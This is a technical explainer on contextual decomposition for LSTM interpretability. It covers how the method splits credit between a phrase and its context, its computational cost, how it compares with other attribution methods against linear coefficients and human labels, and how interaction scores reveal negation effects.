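After word $r$, no further word enters the inside term, but the inside part keeps changing because the hidden state still carries $\beta_{t-1}$ into every gate and the candidate update. The phrase therefore still has a share of each. Products of those shares with one another and with intercepts still count as inside, so they can keep adding to the phrase's part of the memory long after its last word.

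Later words affect what is stored, mostly through the forget gate. Take an invented review, "my favorite once", with "favorite" in focus. Suppose the numerical example above describes one memory entry at "favorite", and that the entry was empty before. It then holds 0.18, of which 0.38 is inside and −0.20 outside. At "once", the forget gate for this entry drops to 0.2, with shares of 0.1 from the phrase, −0.5 from the context and 0.6 from the intercept. Ignoring anything new that the LSTM writes at this step, the entry changes as follows:

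| Old part | Forget gate's share | Product | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, 0.38 | Phrase and intercept, 0.7 | 0.266 | inside |
| Inside, 0.38 | Context, −0.5 | −0.190 | outside |
| Outside, −0.20 | Whole gate, 0.2 | −0.040 | outside |

The total is 0.036, which equals 0.2 × 0.18, as it must. The LSTM has erased four fifths of the entry, but the inside part has fallen by less than a third, because CD counts most of the erasure as a negative contribution from the context. This lets "favorite" keep a positive score in a review where a later word cancels it. If the analyst put "favorite once" in focus, the term for "once" would go into the inside term, and its effect on the gate would count towards the phrase.

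The same rule shrinks the phrase's part when the context holds a gate open. Suppose that for ten words after the phrase the forget gate stays at 0.95, with shares of 0.05 from the phrase, 0.20 from the context and 0.70 from the intercept. The LSTM keeps $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of what the phrase stored. The inside part keeps only $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, unless the phrase writes more through the hidden state. About nine tenths of the surviving memory has moved to the outside part, although all of it came from the phrase and the context only preserved it.

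A phrase early in a long text may therefore get a low score even if the LSTM retains its information well. Jumelet and colleagues describe this loss for verb agreement, where the subject can be several words before the verb. The loss also makes it risky to compare the scores of two phrases at very different distances from the end of a text.

### From the last state to a score

After the last word, the phrase's score for class $k$ is $W_k\beta_T$, and the remainder's is $W_k\gamma_T$. In the review "my favorite once", the two parts of the memory entry are 0.266 and −0.230, and the tanh formula turns them into shares of 0.261 and −0.225. Multiplying these by the output gate, 0.5, and the positive class's weight, 3, gives 0.39 and −0.34, so together they add only 0.05 to the positive logit. A full score sums such terms over all entries of the hidden state, which has 168 entries in Murdoch and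 colleagues' LSTM for SST.

"Favorite" scores 0.39, while the total is 0.05. By CD's accounting, the word pushed towards the positive class before the effect of "once" on the memory. The score doesn't mean that the word made the final prediction much more positive.

If the output layer has an intercept, it belongs to neither part. According to a comment in INK Lab's code, the two scores should add up to the LSTM's output minus that intercept. Jumelet and colleagues also keep the intercept separate, as a third term beside the inside and outside scores.

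With two classes, a phrase gets two scores. Murdoch and colleagues plot the difference between them and report that, up to a factor of two, it is essentially the same as either score alone. This is expected, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, so each training step changes the two rows of $W$ by equal amounts in opposite directions. The two scores therefore tend to be nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

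The recursion also works for networks with more than one LSTM. When one layer feeds another, Jumelet and colleagues pass the inside and outside parts upwards as well as forwards, adding each to the corresponding part in the layer above. Arras and colleagues adapted CD to a bidirectional LSTM, in which a second network reads the text backwards and the output layer takes the final states of both. Concatenating the inside parts of the two final states gives the inside part of the combined state. For other kinds of network, Singh and colleagues replace the LSTM equations with a rule for each type of layer, such as convolution, and require the two parts to add up to each layer's exact output.

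### What it costs

Each phrase needs its own decomposed forward pass. Singh and colleagues describe one such pass as requiring computation comparable to an ordinary one, and counting the operations for an LSTM supports this. The forget gate, the input gate and the candidate each multiply their matrix $V$ by two vectors instead of one, while the multiplications by $W$ stay the same. For Murdoch and colleagues' SST network, with embeddings of 300 numbers and 168 hidden units, this adds about 27% to the multiplications in the matrix products. CD also evaluates each split gate at four sums instead of one, which adds little computation by comparison.

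The number of phrases matters more. Scoring every word of a text separately takes $T$ passes of $T$ steps each, so Arras and colleagues list the cost as growing with $T^2$, compared with about $2T$ steps for LRP. Scoring every run of consecutive words is more expensive still, because a text has $T(T+1)/2$ of them:

| Words in text | Steps for all words, LRP | Steps for all words, CD | Steps for all runs of words, CD |
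|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 400 | 4,200 |
| 40 | 80 | 1,600 | 32,800 |
| 160 | 320 | 25,600 | 2,060,800 |

An average Yelp review has 160 words, so going through all its phrases takes about 63 times as many steps as for a 40-word review, the maximum length Murdoch and colleagues set.

The inside part is zero until the phrase begins, so an implementation can take the starting state for every phrase from one ordinary pass and begin each decomposed pass at word $q$. For single words this roughly halves the number of decomposed steps, but that number still grows quadratically. INK Lab's copy of the code instead starts from the first word each time.

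CD is more efficient than LRP when a network has many possible outputs. One CD pass produces $\beta_T$, and multiplying it by $W$ gives the phrase's score for every class, whereas LRP starts its backward pass from the one output being explained. In a language model, every word in the vocabulary is a class, and Jumelet and colleagues cite this efficiency as a reason CD extends easily to such models.

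## Comparing phrase scores with linear models and human labels

CD's two parts add up to the logit even if the method divides the credit badly, so checking the division requires a comparison with something outside the method. Murdoch and colleagues compared CD's scores with the weights of a linear classifier, which anyone can read directly, and with the sentiment that people had assigned to phrases in SST. CD did best in most of these comparisons, but later researchers questioned whether an LSTM should agree with a linear model or a human reader.

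### Word scores and regression coefficients

The simplest test compares scores for single words. A logistic regression on words gives each word a fixed score, its coefficient. Murdoch and colleagues used CD and four other methods to score the words of the validation set in their LSTM. For each method, they plotted the scores against the words' coefficients and calculated the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

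| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |

On SST, CD correlated slightly better than integrated gradients, and both were far ahead of the rest. On Yelp, cell decomposition did best and CD came second. Based on the squared correlations, the coefficients account for about 57% of the variance in CD's word scores on SST but only 27% on Yelp.

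Integrated gradients needed two adjustments to do this well. Murdoch and colleagues divided its scores in each review by their standard deviation and left out about 6% of the Yelp reviews because numerical problems made the method's output unusable.

### Positive words inside negative phrases

CD's main selling point is its phrase scores, which the word test doesn't evaluate. In "used to be my favorite", the coefficient of "favorite" is in the 93rd percentile, yet the four other methods score the word as neutral or highly negative. CD scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues found a similar pattern in "not worth the time".

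They then searched the Yelp data for more strongly positive or negative phrases of at most five words that contain a shorter phrase with strongly opposite sentiment. They counted a phrase as strong if a logistic regression with a separate weight for each short run of words gave it an absolute score above 1.5. Each method then scored the shorter phrases. A method that detects the opposite sentiment should give the positive ones clearly higher scores than the negative ones.

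The two distributions of scores were clearly separate for CD but nearly identical for each of the four other methods. The evidence consists of plots, with no number for the size of the separation. For three of the four other methods, the phrase scores were just sums of word scores.

### Half a review with the opposite sentiment

The same pattern can occur on a larger scale. One SST review praises the actress Robin Tunney and then, after a "but", complains about her choices. Only CD gave the praise a positive score. Murdoch and colleagues searched SST for similar reviews, in which a phrase covering one third to two thirds of the text has the opposite label to the review. They compared the scores of the positive and negative phrases.

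To measure the separation they used the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Let $F_-(s)$ be the fraction of negative phrases with a score of $s$ or lower, and $F_+(s)$ the same fraction for positive phrases. Then

$$D = \max_s\,\big[F_-(s) - F_+(s)\big]$$

Suppose 90% of the negative phrases but only 16% of the positive ones score below some threshold. The gap is 0.74, and $D$ is the largest such gap at any threshold. $D$ is 1 if some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Because the statistic is one-sided, it is 0 both when the distributions coincide and when they are reversed, with the negative phrases scoring higher.

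$D$ can also be read as a success rate. If an analyst picks the best threshold and calls every phrase above it positive, the average of the success rates on positive and negative phrases is $(1+D)/2$:

| Method | $D$ | Success rate at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 | 87.0% |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Leave one out | 0.58 | 79.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 66.5% |
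| Cell decomposition | 0 | 50.0% |

Cell decomposition had the distributions reversed, with higher scores for negative phrases than for positive ones.

The best threshold can be anywhere, so $D$ measures whether the scores are in the right order and ignores their signs. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases but still reached a $D$ of 0.33, because the negative phrases tended to score even lower. Someone who judges a phrase's sentiment by its sign in a heat map would therefore do worse with this method than its $D$ suggests.

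The ranking also differs a lot from the one for single words. Integrated gradients was close to CD on SST words but fell to fourth here, and gradient times input rose from last to second. A method's agreement with coefficients on single words is therefore a poor guide to how it handles phrases. CD is the only method that did well in both tests, which Murdoch and colleagues call strong evidence for its superiority.

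### Should an LSTM agree with a linear model?

Arras and colleagues consider agreement with a linear model's coefficients an inadequate test, because a linear model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can take into account. They raise the same objection to the phrase tests, because neither the weights for short runs of words nor the SST labels depend on the rest of the sentence.

This objection has some merit because the LSTM outperforms the logistic regression by four percentage points on SST, and that lead must come from something other than fixed word weights. A method whose scores matched the coefficients perfectly would describe the logistic regression and miss whatever the LSTM does better.

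Murdoch and colleagues expected a meaningful relationship between the two sets of scores, which is weaker than expecting them to match. They write that people generally treat the coefficients of a sufficiently accurate logistic regression as a "gold standard" for interpretability, and that in sentiment analysis the coefficients rank words sensibly. The two models' accuracies on SST, 87.2% and 83.2%, also support this expectation. Both models must be right on at least 70.4% of the test sentences, which would be surprising if their scores for words like "awful" and "wonderful" were unrelated.

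It is also hard to find a better standard for a network trained on real reviews. In his thesis, Murdoch notes that researchers have no consensus on how to evaluate explanations, and that they often fall back on a few hand-picked examples that look reasonable. He calls such evidence limited and unfalsifiable. A correlation over a whole dataset can at least come out badly, as it did for gradient times input. (He considers networks trained on data with known rules a partial solution.)

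I think the correlation coefficients are useful for ruling out bad methods but much less useful for ranking good ones. A correlation near zero would be strong evidence against a method.

The gap between 0.758 and 0.724 is harder to interpret, because the method that scored 0.724 might differ from the linear model in the same places the LSTM does.

Human labels raise a similar problem, because the network may not process a phrase the way a person reads it. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, give the example of the heat map of "used to be my favorite", where CD's scores match a person's reading. To show how far a model can depart from human reasoning, they trained BERT, a transformer, to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. No person could answer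 sensibly without the question, so an accurate explanation of those answers would look wrong to a human judge.

Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with people carries some information. Methods such as CD don't use the human labels, so any resemblance between the scores and the labels has to come through the network. Their experiment also used a different task and type of model, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not that it happened in the sentiment LSTMs.

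In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024), two people labelled the sentiment of words and phrases in 30 examples. The rank correlation between one annotator's labels and the model's scores was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The paper largely avoids interpreting the phrase result because it was hard to determine which phrases should have a nonzero score.

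The SST labels also suit CD better than they suit the other methods, because annotators rated each phrase by itself. Jin and colleagues point out that leave-one-out, for example, gives "interesting" a negative score in "not interesting", because the text becomes less negative without it. That score correctly measures the effect of removing the word, which differs from the word's own sentiment. Similarly, in the Tunney review, the word "but" may reduce the effect of the praise on the LSTM's prediction, in which case a score near zero for the praise would be accurate.

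### The demand for context independence

Jin and colleagues kept both standards but argued that CD's scores are the wrong kind of score. They want to explain a prediction as a hierarchy in which words combine into phrases and phrases into a sentence, with a score at every level. They ask for two properties:

- **Non-additivity.** The score of a phrase should not simply be the sum of its words' scores. CD satisfies this.
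- **Context independence.** A phrase $p$ should get the same score in any two sentences $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that contain it, so $\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$.

Jin and colleagues argue for context independence, meaning that a phrase's score should not depend on any other word in the sentence. When two phrases combine, the extra effect of the combination is the score of the combined phrase minus the scores of its two parts. If the score of "interesting" already reflects the "not" before it, this subtraction no longer isolates that effect, so each part needs a score that does not depend on the other. The same reasoning applies to every other word in the sentence, because a phrase in a hierarchy eventually combines with all of them.

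CD fails this test because a phrase's share of a gate depends on the outside term, as the tanh examples showed. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, repeats both properties as requirements for methods based on CD.

### Averaging over sampled contexts

As a remedy, Jin and colleagues propose averaging over many contexts. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", they replace the neighbouring words with other plausible ones, measure the effect of "very" in each version, and take the mean. A language model trained on the classifier's training data supplies the replacements. In the main experiments, it filled in 10 words next to the phrase, 20 times. Words further away stay the same, so the score is only approximately independent of context.

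Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies this idea to leave-one-out. Let $s(p, \hat{x}_k)$ be the network's score for a class when phrase $p$ stands in the $k$-th sampled context, and $s(\varnothing, \hat{x}_k)$ the score when padding replaces the phrase. With $K$ samples,

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(p, \hat{x}_k) - s(\varnothing, \hat{x}_k)\big]$$

SOC needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any type of model. Scoring one phrase with 20 samples takes 40 runs of the network.

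Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) instead changes CD from within. At each activation function $\sigma$, it records the input $h_k$ that the function receives in each sampled context, and computes the new inside part as

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\sigma(h_k) - \sigma(h_k - \beta)\big]$$

Each bracket is the change in the activation when the phrase's term is removed. Suppose the inside term is 2 and outside terms of −1 and +1 are equally common among the samples. For tanh, the two brackets are 1.52 and 0.23. SCD assigns their average, 0.88, in both sentences, whereas CD assigned 1.24 in one and 0.60 in the other.

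SCD also treats products differently. When two states with parts $\beta_1 + \gamma_1$ and $\beta_2 + \gamma_2$ multiply, the inside part is the average of

$$(\beta_1+\gamma_1)\odot(\beta_2+\gamma_2) - \gamma_1\odot\gamma_2 = \beta_1\odot\beta_2 + \beta_1\odot\gamma_2 + \gamma_1\odot\beta_2$$

The last two terms mix phrase and context. CD assigns them to everything outside the phrase, while SCD assigns their average over the samples to the phrase. SCD therefore adds sampling and also reverses one of CD's central choices, and either change could explain a difference in results.

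### Results on an LSTM and on BERT

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on two models, a one-layer LSTM and a BERT model, which had 82% and 92% accuracy on SST. They correlated word scores with the coefficients of a linear model, and phrase scores with the SST phrase labels, which they had not used to train either network.

| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
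|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.233 | 0.307 |
| Leave one out | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| Phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.489 |
| GradSHAP | 0.702 | 0.540 | 0.507 | 0.599 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.602 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.663 |

GradSHAP is related to integrated gradients. The "phrase alone" baseline scores a phrase by feeding it to the network without the rest of the sentence and using the output as the score. Jin and colleagues say earlier work had neglected this baseline.

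CD was designed for LSTMs, but on the LSTM its correlations for both words and phrases were lower than those of every other method in the table except the variant of CD by Singh and colleagues, which scored 0.250 for words and 0.186 for phrases. SCD and SOC did better than CD on both networks, and the gap was much larger on BERT. However, CD's original equations cover only LSTMs, so the BERT figures are for an adaptation of the method.

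CD did relatively better on other data. For words in an LSTM trained on Yelp, its correlation was 0.745, higher than GradSHAP (0.739) and leave-one-out (0.694) but lower than scoring the phrase alone (0.791). On TACRED, where the model has to name the relation between two entities in a sentence, CD reached 0.651 on the LSTM, compared with 0.577 for scoring the phrase alone. SCD and SOC beat CD on both datasets.

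CD's word correlation was lower than in 2018 on SST (0.623 versus 0.758) but much higher on Yelp (0.745 versus 0.520). The networks and linear models differed, so only comparisons within one study are informative.

Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by how much they would trust the model after seeing them. For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked significantly higher than CD and the phrase alone. This matters for presenting explanations to users, but people can trust a model more after seeing an inaccurate explanation.

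### The phrase on its own

CD's most awkward result came on SST, where running the phrase alone through the LSTM gave scores that correlated better with the human labels. This baseline ignores the rest of the sentence, so it cannot measure what the phrase contributed there. It did well partly because people also rated the SST phrases without the surrounding sentence. A high correlation with these labels is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a phrase's contribution to a particular prediction.

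The result still counts against using CD only to find how an LSTM scores a phrase in isolation. Running the phrase through the network by itself is simpler and, on SST, agreed better with human labels.

The phrase-alone baseline also has a weakness, because a network may respond unpredictably to a fragment unlike anything in its training data. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this by training an LSTM on the usual sentences plus isolated words with inverted labels. This network was as accurate on sentences as the original, but the baseline's word correlation fell to −0.38 and its phrase correlation to 0.09. SCD and SOC kept word correlations above 0.60 and phrase correlations above 0.55. The paper does not report CD's result on this network. The baseline accurately measured the network's response to isolated words, but training had inverted that response, so the scores were useless as a guide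 to how the network treats the same words in a sentence.

BERT seems to be sensitive to how one removes the context. Jin and colleagues switched off BERT's attention to all the other words, and the word correlation was only 0.201. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, replaced the other words with underscores instead and subtracted the output for a sentence made up entirely of underscores:

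$$\phi(p) = f(p \text{ with all other words blank}) - f(\text{all words blank})$$

On their BERT model, this gave correlations of 0.809 for words and 0.836 for phrases, compared with 0.709 and 0.742 for SCD and 0.768 and 0.794 for SOC. These figures cover only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, which tends to raise correlations, so they are not comparable with the table above. But Tsang and colleagues report similar relative performance at other cut-offs. So on BERT too, a score that ignores the rest of the sentence can match these standards better than scores that sample it.

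### Two different questions about a phrase

Suppose one restaurant review contains "still my favorite" and another contains "once my favorite". A context-independent method gives "my favorite" the same score in both. That score describes the phrase's general effect on the network's predictions, which is useful for finding words that a classifier has learned incorrectly. It cannot show that the phrase helped make the prediction positive for one review and had little effect on the prediction for the other.

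Averaging can also hide differences in meaning. "Cheap" is praise for drinks but criticism for furniture, so if the sampled contexts include both, the average may be close to zero even though the network scores the word correctly every time.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes the task a global explanation problem, one about a model's average behaviour, but they argue that a hierarchy of such scores can still explain a single prediction. Longer phrases include more of the context. For example, "once my favorite" has its own score, and the difference from the score of "my favorite" shows where the sentiment changes. This works well when the relevant words are next to each other. If a word at the start of a review changes the effect of one at the end, the change appears only when two large phrases combine, and the hierarchy doesn't show which words caused it.

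By contrast, Arras and colleagues compare only methods that reflect how the model itself processes a single input, and exclude those that average or smooth the explanation using other data. Murdoch similarly points out in his thesis that interactions can make the same feature matter more in one example than in another, and that scores for individual predictions can show this difference but scores for a whole dataset cannot.

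The argument from combining phrases also justifies a weaker requirement than the one Jin and colleagues propose. To measure the effect of combining "not" with "interesting", an analyst needs a score for "interesting" that does not depend on "not". The score can still depend on the rest of the review, and it should if the question is how the two words combined in that review. It needs to be independent of the entire context only if the analyst wants a general fact about the network.

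Their criticism does apply to the CD paper's description of its score as the contribution made solely by the phrase. The score still varies with the context, and it does not fully account for what the phrase did in the sentence.

Some of CD's disadvantage in the tests arises because its word scores depend on context. A linear coefficient is the same in every sentence, so a score that varies between sentences cannot match it perfectly, even if the word's contribution really does vary. If a fifth of the variance in a method's word scores comes from context, the correlation between those scores and the coefficients cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89.

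Jin and colleagues also report correlations after averaging each word's or phrase's scores over all its occurrences in the SST test data. For words in the LSTM, averaging raised CD's correlation from 0.623 to 0.696 and SCD's only from 0.715 to 0.735, which cut the gap between them by more than half. For phrases, CD's correlation barely changed, from 0.473 to 0.478, and SCD's was still much higher, at 0.569. Long phrases rarely occur more than once, so there was little to average, and it is unclear how much of the gap for phrases is due to context.

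## Negation and other interactions between words

A linear model cannot learn that "not" reverses "good". To test whether their LSTM had learned the reversal, Murdoch and colleagues compared CD's score for a negated phrase with its scores for the two parts. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of words that don't overlap. Their interaction score for a given class is

$$I(A,B) = \mathrm{CD}(A\cup B) - \mathrm{CD}(A) - \mathrm{CD}(B)$$

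The interaction score is zero when the score for two sets of words together equals the sum of their separate scores, so a method that scores phrases by adding up word scores always gives zero. Of the five methods Murdoch and colleagues compared, only CD and leave-one-out can give a nonzero score. The two sets don't have to be adjacent, because CD only requires each word to be marked as in focus or not.

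### What the subtraction isolates

When CD scores "good" alone, it treats "not" as context and excludes every product of the two words from the score. It also excludes these products when it scores "not" alone, but includes them when it scores both words together. Subtracting the two single-word scores from the joint score therefore removes what each word contributes alone or together with an intercept, and leaves the products that join the two words.

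Suppose the LSTM has just read "not" and now reads "good". If the shares of the gates stay fixed, the interaction in the new memory is

$$i^{\text{not}}\odot g^{\text{good}} + i^{\text{good}}\odot g^{\text{not}} + f^{\text{good}}\odot c^{\text{not}}$$

In the first product, "not" changes how much of the update from "good" the input gate lets through. In the last product, "good" changes how much of the memory from "not" the LSTM keeps.

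In an invented example, a memory entry is empty before the LSTM reads "good". The input gate is 0.6, the sum of −0.3 from "not", 0.3 from "good" and 0.6 from the intercept. The candidate update is −0.3, the sum of −1.0 from "not" and 0.7 from "good".

| In focus | Products that count as inside | Inside part |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| "not" | (−0.3) × (−1.0) + 0.6 × (−1.0) | −0.30 |
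| "not good" | 0.6 × (−0.3) | −0.18 |

The interaction is −0.18 − 0.63 + 0.30 = −0.51, which is the sum of the two products that join the words, (−0.3) × 0.7 and 0.3 × (−1.0).

In practice, CD recalculates the shares whenever the focus changes. Suppose two words each add 1 to the input of a tanh and the rest of the review adds −1. The two-term formula gives each word 0.76 when it is in focus alone, but gives the pair only 1.24. The interaction, which is the pair's share minus the two separate shares, is −0.28, even though the example involves no multiplication by a gate. If the rest of the review adds nothing, each word gets 0.48 and the pair gets 0.96, so the interaction is zero.

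An interaction score therefore combines the products between two words with a remainder that depends on the surrounding text, and Murdoch and colleagues don't separate the two. This dependence on the surrounding text is part of why Jin and colleagues wanted scores that are independent of context.

### The search for negations

Murdoch and colleagues collected negations from the SST training set, where the parse tree divides each phrase into two smaller ones. They looked for phrases of fewer than ten words in which the first part had a negation word among its first two words and the second part was labeled positive or negative. The eleven negation words included "not", "n't", "never", "lacks" and "remotely". Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted phrases that were positive or negative as a whole and whose second part merely contained a positive or negative phrase.

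A negation counted as positive or negative according to the label of the whole phrase, so "isn't a bad film" is positive and "isn't very interesting" is negative. Murdoch and colleagues calculated the interaction in each phrase by subtracting the scores of the negation term and the negated part from the score of the whole. For reference, they also calculated the interactions in all phrases of fewer than five words.

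With CD, positive and negative negations had clearly separate distributions, centred on the outer edges of the reference distribution, so negation was among the strongest interactions that CD found in this LSTM. With leave-one-out, the two distributions overlapped noticeably around zero, which Murdoch and colleagues interpret as a high rate of missed negations. They present this evidence as a plot and do not give the number of phrases or a measure of the separation.

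With leave-one-out, the subtraction also reverses the sign of the words' joint effect. Blanking out either "not" or "good" removes that effect, so both word scores include it, as does the phrase score. Subtracting both word scores from the phrase score therefore leaves the joint effect with its sign reversed. For example, suppose the network's output is 2 for "good", −2 for "not good", and 0 for "not" or for a blank text. Leave-one-out then gives "not" −4, "good" −2 and the phrase −2, so the interaction is +4 even though the negation made the output more negative. A reversed sign would only mirror the plot, so it cannot explain the overlap.

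Murdoch and colleagues conclude that their LSTM learned a negation mechanism. Their result supports the view that the effect of "not" depends on the next word, but the way they selected the phrases makes some separation likely. In a negative negation, people labelled the whole phrase negative and usually labelled the negated part positive. If a method gives both the right sign, subtracting the part from the whole gives a negative number, whatever happens inside the network. So the separation is good evidence that CD's scores follow the labels even where a phrase and its parts disagree. It is weaker evidence about how the gates produce the reversal, and it comes from a single network, which the researchers observed but did not alter.

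### Disabling the mechanism

A more direct test is to disable the suspected mechanism and see what the network can no longer do. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) did this in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, on Yelp reviews. As this network processes a review, its hidden state moves along a line, and its position on the line encodes the current prediction. Words such as "awesome" and "awful" push the state in opposite directions.

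"Not" and "extremely" instead push the state off the line. While the state is off the line, the network responds differently to the words that follow. After "not", positive words have a more negative effect than usual, and negative words have a more positive one. The state returns to the line over the next five to ten words. Hundreds of words acted as modifiers in this way, but two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where they pushed the state.

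Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the three main modifier directions from the hidden state at every step. The network still added up the sentiment of individual words, but it no longer responded to "not" or "extremely". Its accuracy fell by roughly four percentage points, about as much as when they shuffled the words of each review. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

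This agrees with how CD accounts for negation. The state left by "not" changes how the network processes "good", and in an LSTM this change can take the form of the product $i^{\text{not}}\odot g^{\text{good}}$. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also trained an LSTM in which modifier words were arranged very similarly, but they describe the removal experiment for the GRU.

They also estimated how much these interactions matter for accuracy. A model that only adds up word weights reached 93.57% on Yelp, compared with 95.84% for the GRU. Letting 400 modifier words change the weights of the words after them, with an effect that faded over time, raised the simple model's accuracy to 95.40%, closing about four fifths of the gap with the GRU.

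### Negation in word-level scores

Arras and colleagues used LRP to examine negation in a bidirectional LSTM with five sentiment classes. They took the 50 words that the network rated most clearly positive, put negations or intensifiers in front of them, and averaged the LRP scores over the pairs whose predicted class changed as expected. They did the same with intensifiers in front of negative words.

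| Pair | Class explained | First word | Second word | Pairs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | 2.5 | −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | very positive | 1.1 | 4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | very negative | 0.8 | 4.3 | 173 |

The words in the table are placeholders. The negations behind "not" were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor".

A heat map of "not good" with these scores shows that the negation is evidence for the negative class and that "good" is evidence against it. The sum, 1.1, is the net evidence from the pair. The heat map can't show whether the negation is negative by itself or only because of the word after it. In this experiment, however, Arras and colleagues kept only negations that the network classified as neutral on their own, so much of the 2.5 is probably a joint effect that LRP assigned to the negation.

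CD's interaction score measures the joint effect of two words separately, but $I(A,B)$ equals $I(B,A)$, so the score doesn't show which word modified the other. Someone also has to choose the pair, whereas LRP scores a whole sentence at once. A 40-word review has 780 pairs of words and far more larger groups. Later methods search for the important groups automatically. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs with about 1,000 parts by relying on the fact that few of the possible interactions matter.

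The LRP averages cover only the cases in which the negation worked. Before Arras and colleagues discarded the less reliable negations, the network had classified 60% of the negated positive words as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as still positive. It failed on almost all negated negative words, classifying 81% as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. Arras and colleagues suspect that negated negative words are rarer in the training data.

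This seems to conflict with the clearly positive interactions that Murdoch and colleagues found for phrases like "isn't a bad film". The networks and phrases were different, but both results could be true even of the same network. Suppose "bad" scores −2, "not" −0.5 and "not bad" −1. The interaction is +1.5, yet the phrase still counts as negative. An interaction score measures how much combining the words shifts the output, which may be too little to change the prediction.

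Recent transformers have a similar gap between responding to negation and getting the answer right. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding "not" shifted the balance between the two candidate answers in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases, but the models preferred the correct answer in only 45% to 58%. When Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%, so those layers had been overriding a correct signal.

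Stronger models still make such errors. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

These studies also distinguish between mechanisms that could produce the same interaction score. A network could suppress the negated concept or build a representation of its opposite, such as "solid" for "not gas". Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the second contributed more.

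### The inside part as a phrase embedding

Murdoch and colleagues calculated scores from $\beta_T$, the inside part of the final hidden state, and also used the vector itself as an embedding of the phrase. They averaged these embeddings over the training and validation sets for each word and two-word interaction, then found the nearest neighbours of a few examples by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors.

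| Example | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| "not bad" | "never dull", "n't drag", "never fails", "without sham", "without missing" |
| "not entertaining" | "not funny", "not engaging", "never satisfactory", "not well", "not fit" |
| "very funny" | "well-put-together piece", "entertaining romp", "very good", "surprisingly sweet", "very well-written" |
| "bad" | "dull", "drag", "awful", "tired", "dreary" |

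The neighbours of "not bad" are mostly negated criticisms, while those of "bad" are plain criticisms. Murdoch and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They show five examples and don't compare the vectors with any other embedding. Adding ordinary word vectors might also put "not bad" close to "never dull", because "not" resembles "never" and "bad" resembles "dull". The LSTM started from pretrained word vectors, so some of these similarities may have existed before it was trained on reviews.

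### Interdependence and syntax

Saphra and Lopez applied the same subtraction to language models, which predict the next word and so have no single class of interest. They used the inside vectors instead of the scores and called the result decompositional interdependence (DI). If $\beta_t(A)$ is the inside part of the hidden state with $A$ in focus, then

$$\mathrm{DI}_t(A,B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_t(A\cup B) - \beta_t(A) - \beta_t(B)\rVert}{\lVert \beta_t(A\cup B)\rVert}$$

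The bars denote the length of a vector, and $t$ is the position of the last word in either set. DI is zero if the two separate contributions add up to the joint contribution. Dividing by the length of the joint contribution makes pairs of different sizes comparable, but it produces very high values when two words largely cancel. In the invented "not good" entry, DI would be 0.51/0.18, or about 2.8. Because a length has no sign, DI does not show whether one word reverses or strengthens the other.

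Saphra and Lopez used DI to study whether an LSTM combines words according to grammar. They measured the grammatical distance between two words by counting the links between them in a dependency tree, which connects each word to the word it modifies. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions" but four from "the".

Saphra and Lopez used their Wikipedia-trained LSTM to measure DI for word pairs in a corpus of parsed English sentences. Words that are close together in a sentence had higher DI, but they also tend to be close in the syntax tree. To separate the two effects, Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs with the same number of words between them. Average DI still broadly fell as distance in the tree grew, most clearly for words further apart in the sentence. The pattern held both for word classes that readily gain new members, such as nouns, and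 for those that rarely do, such as prepositions.

Unlike the negation study, this one did not use sentiment labels in its selection. But the averages cannot show that the LSTM uses grammar itself, since grammatically linked words may also occur together more often. DI also carries over the remainder that arises when CD recalculates its shares. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that errors in dividing credit between words and their interactions are crucial for their measure.

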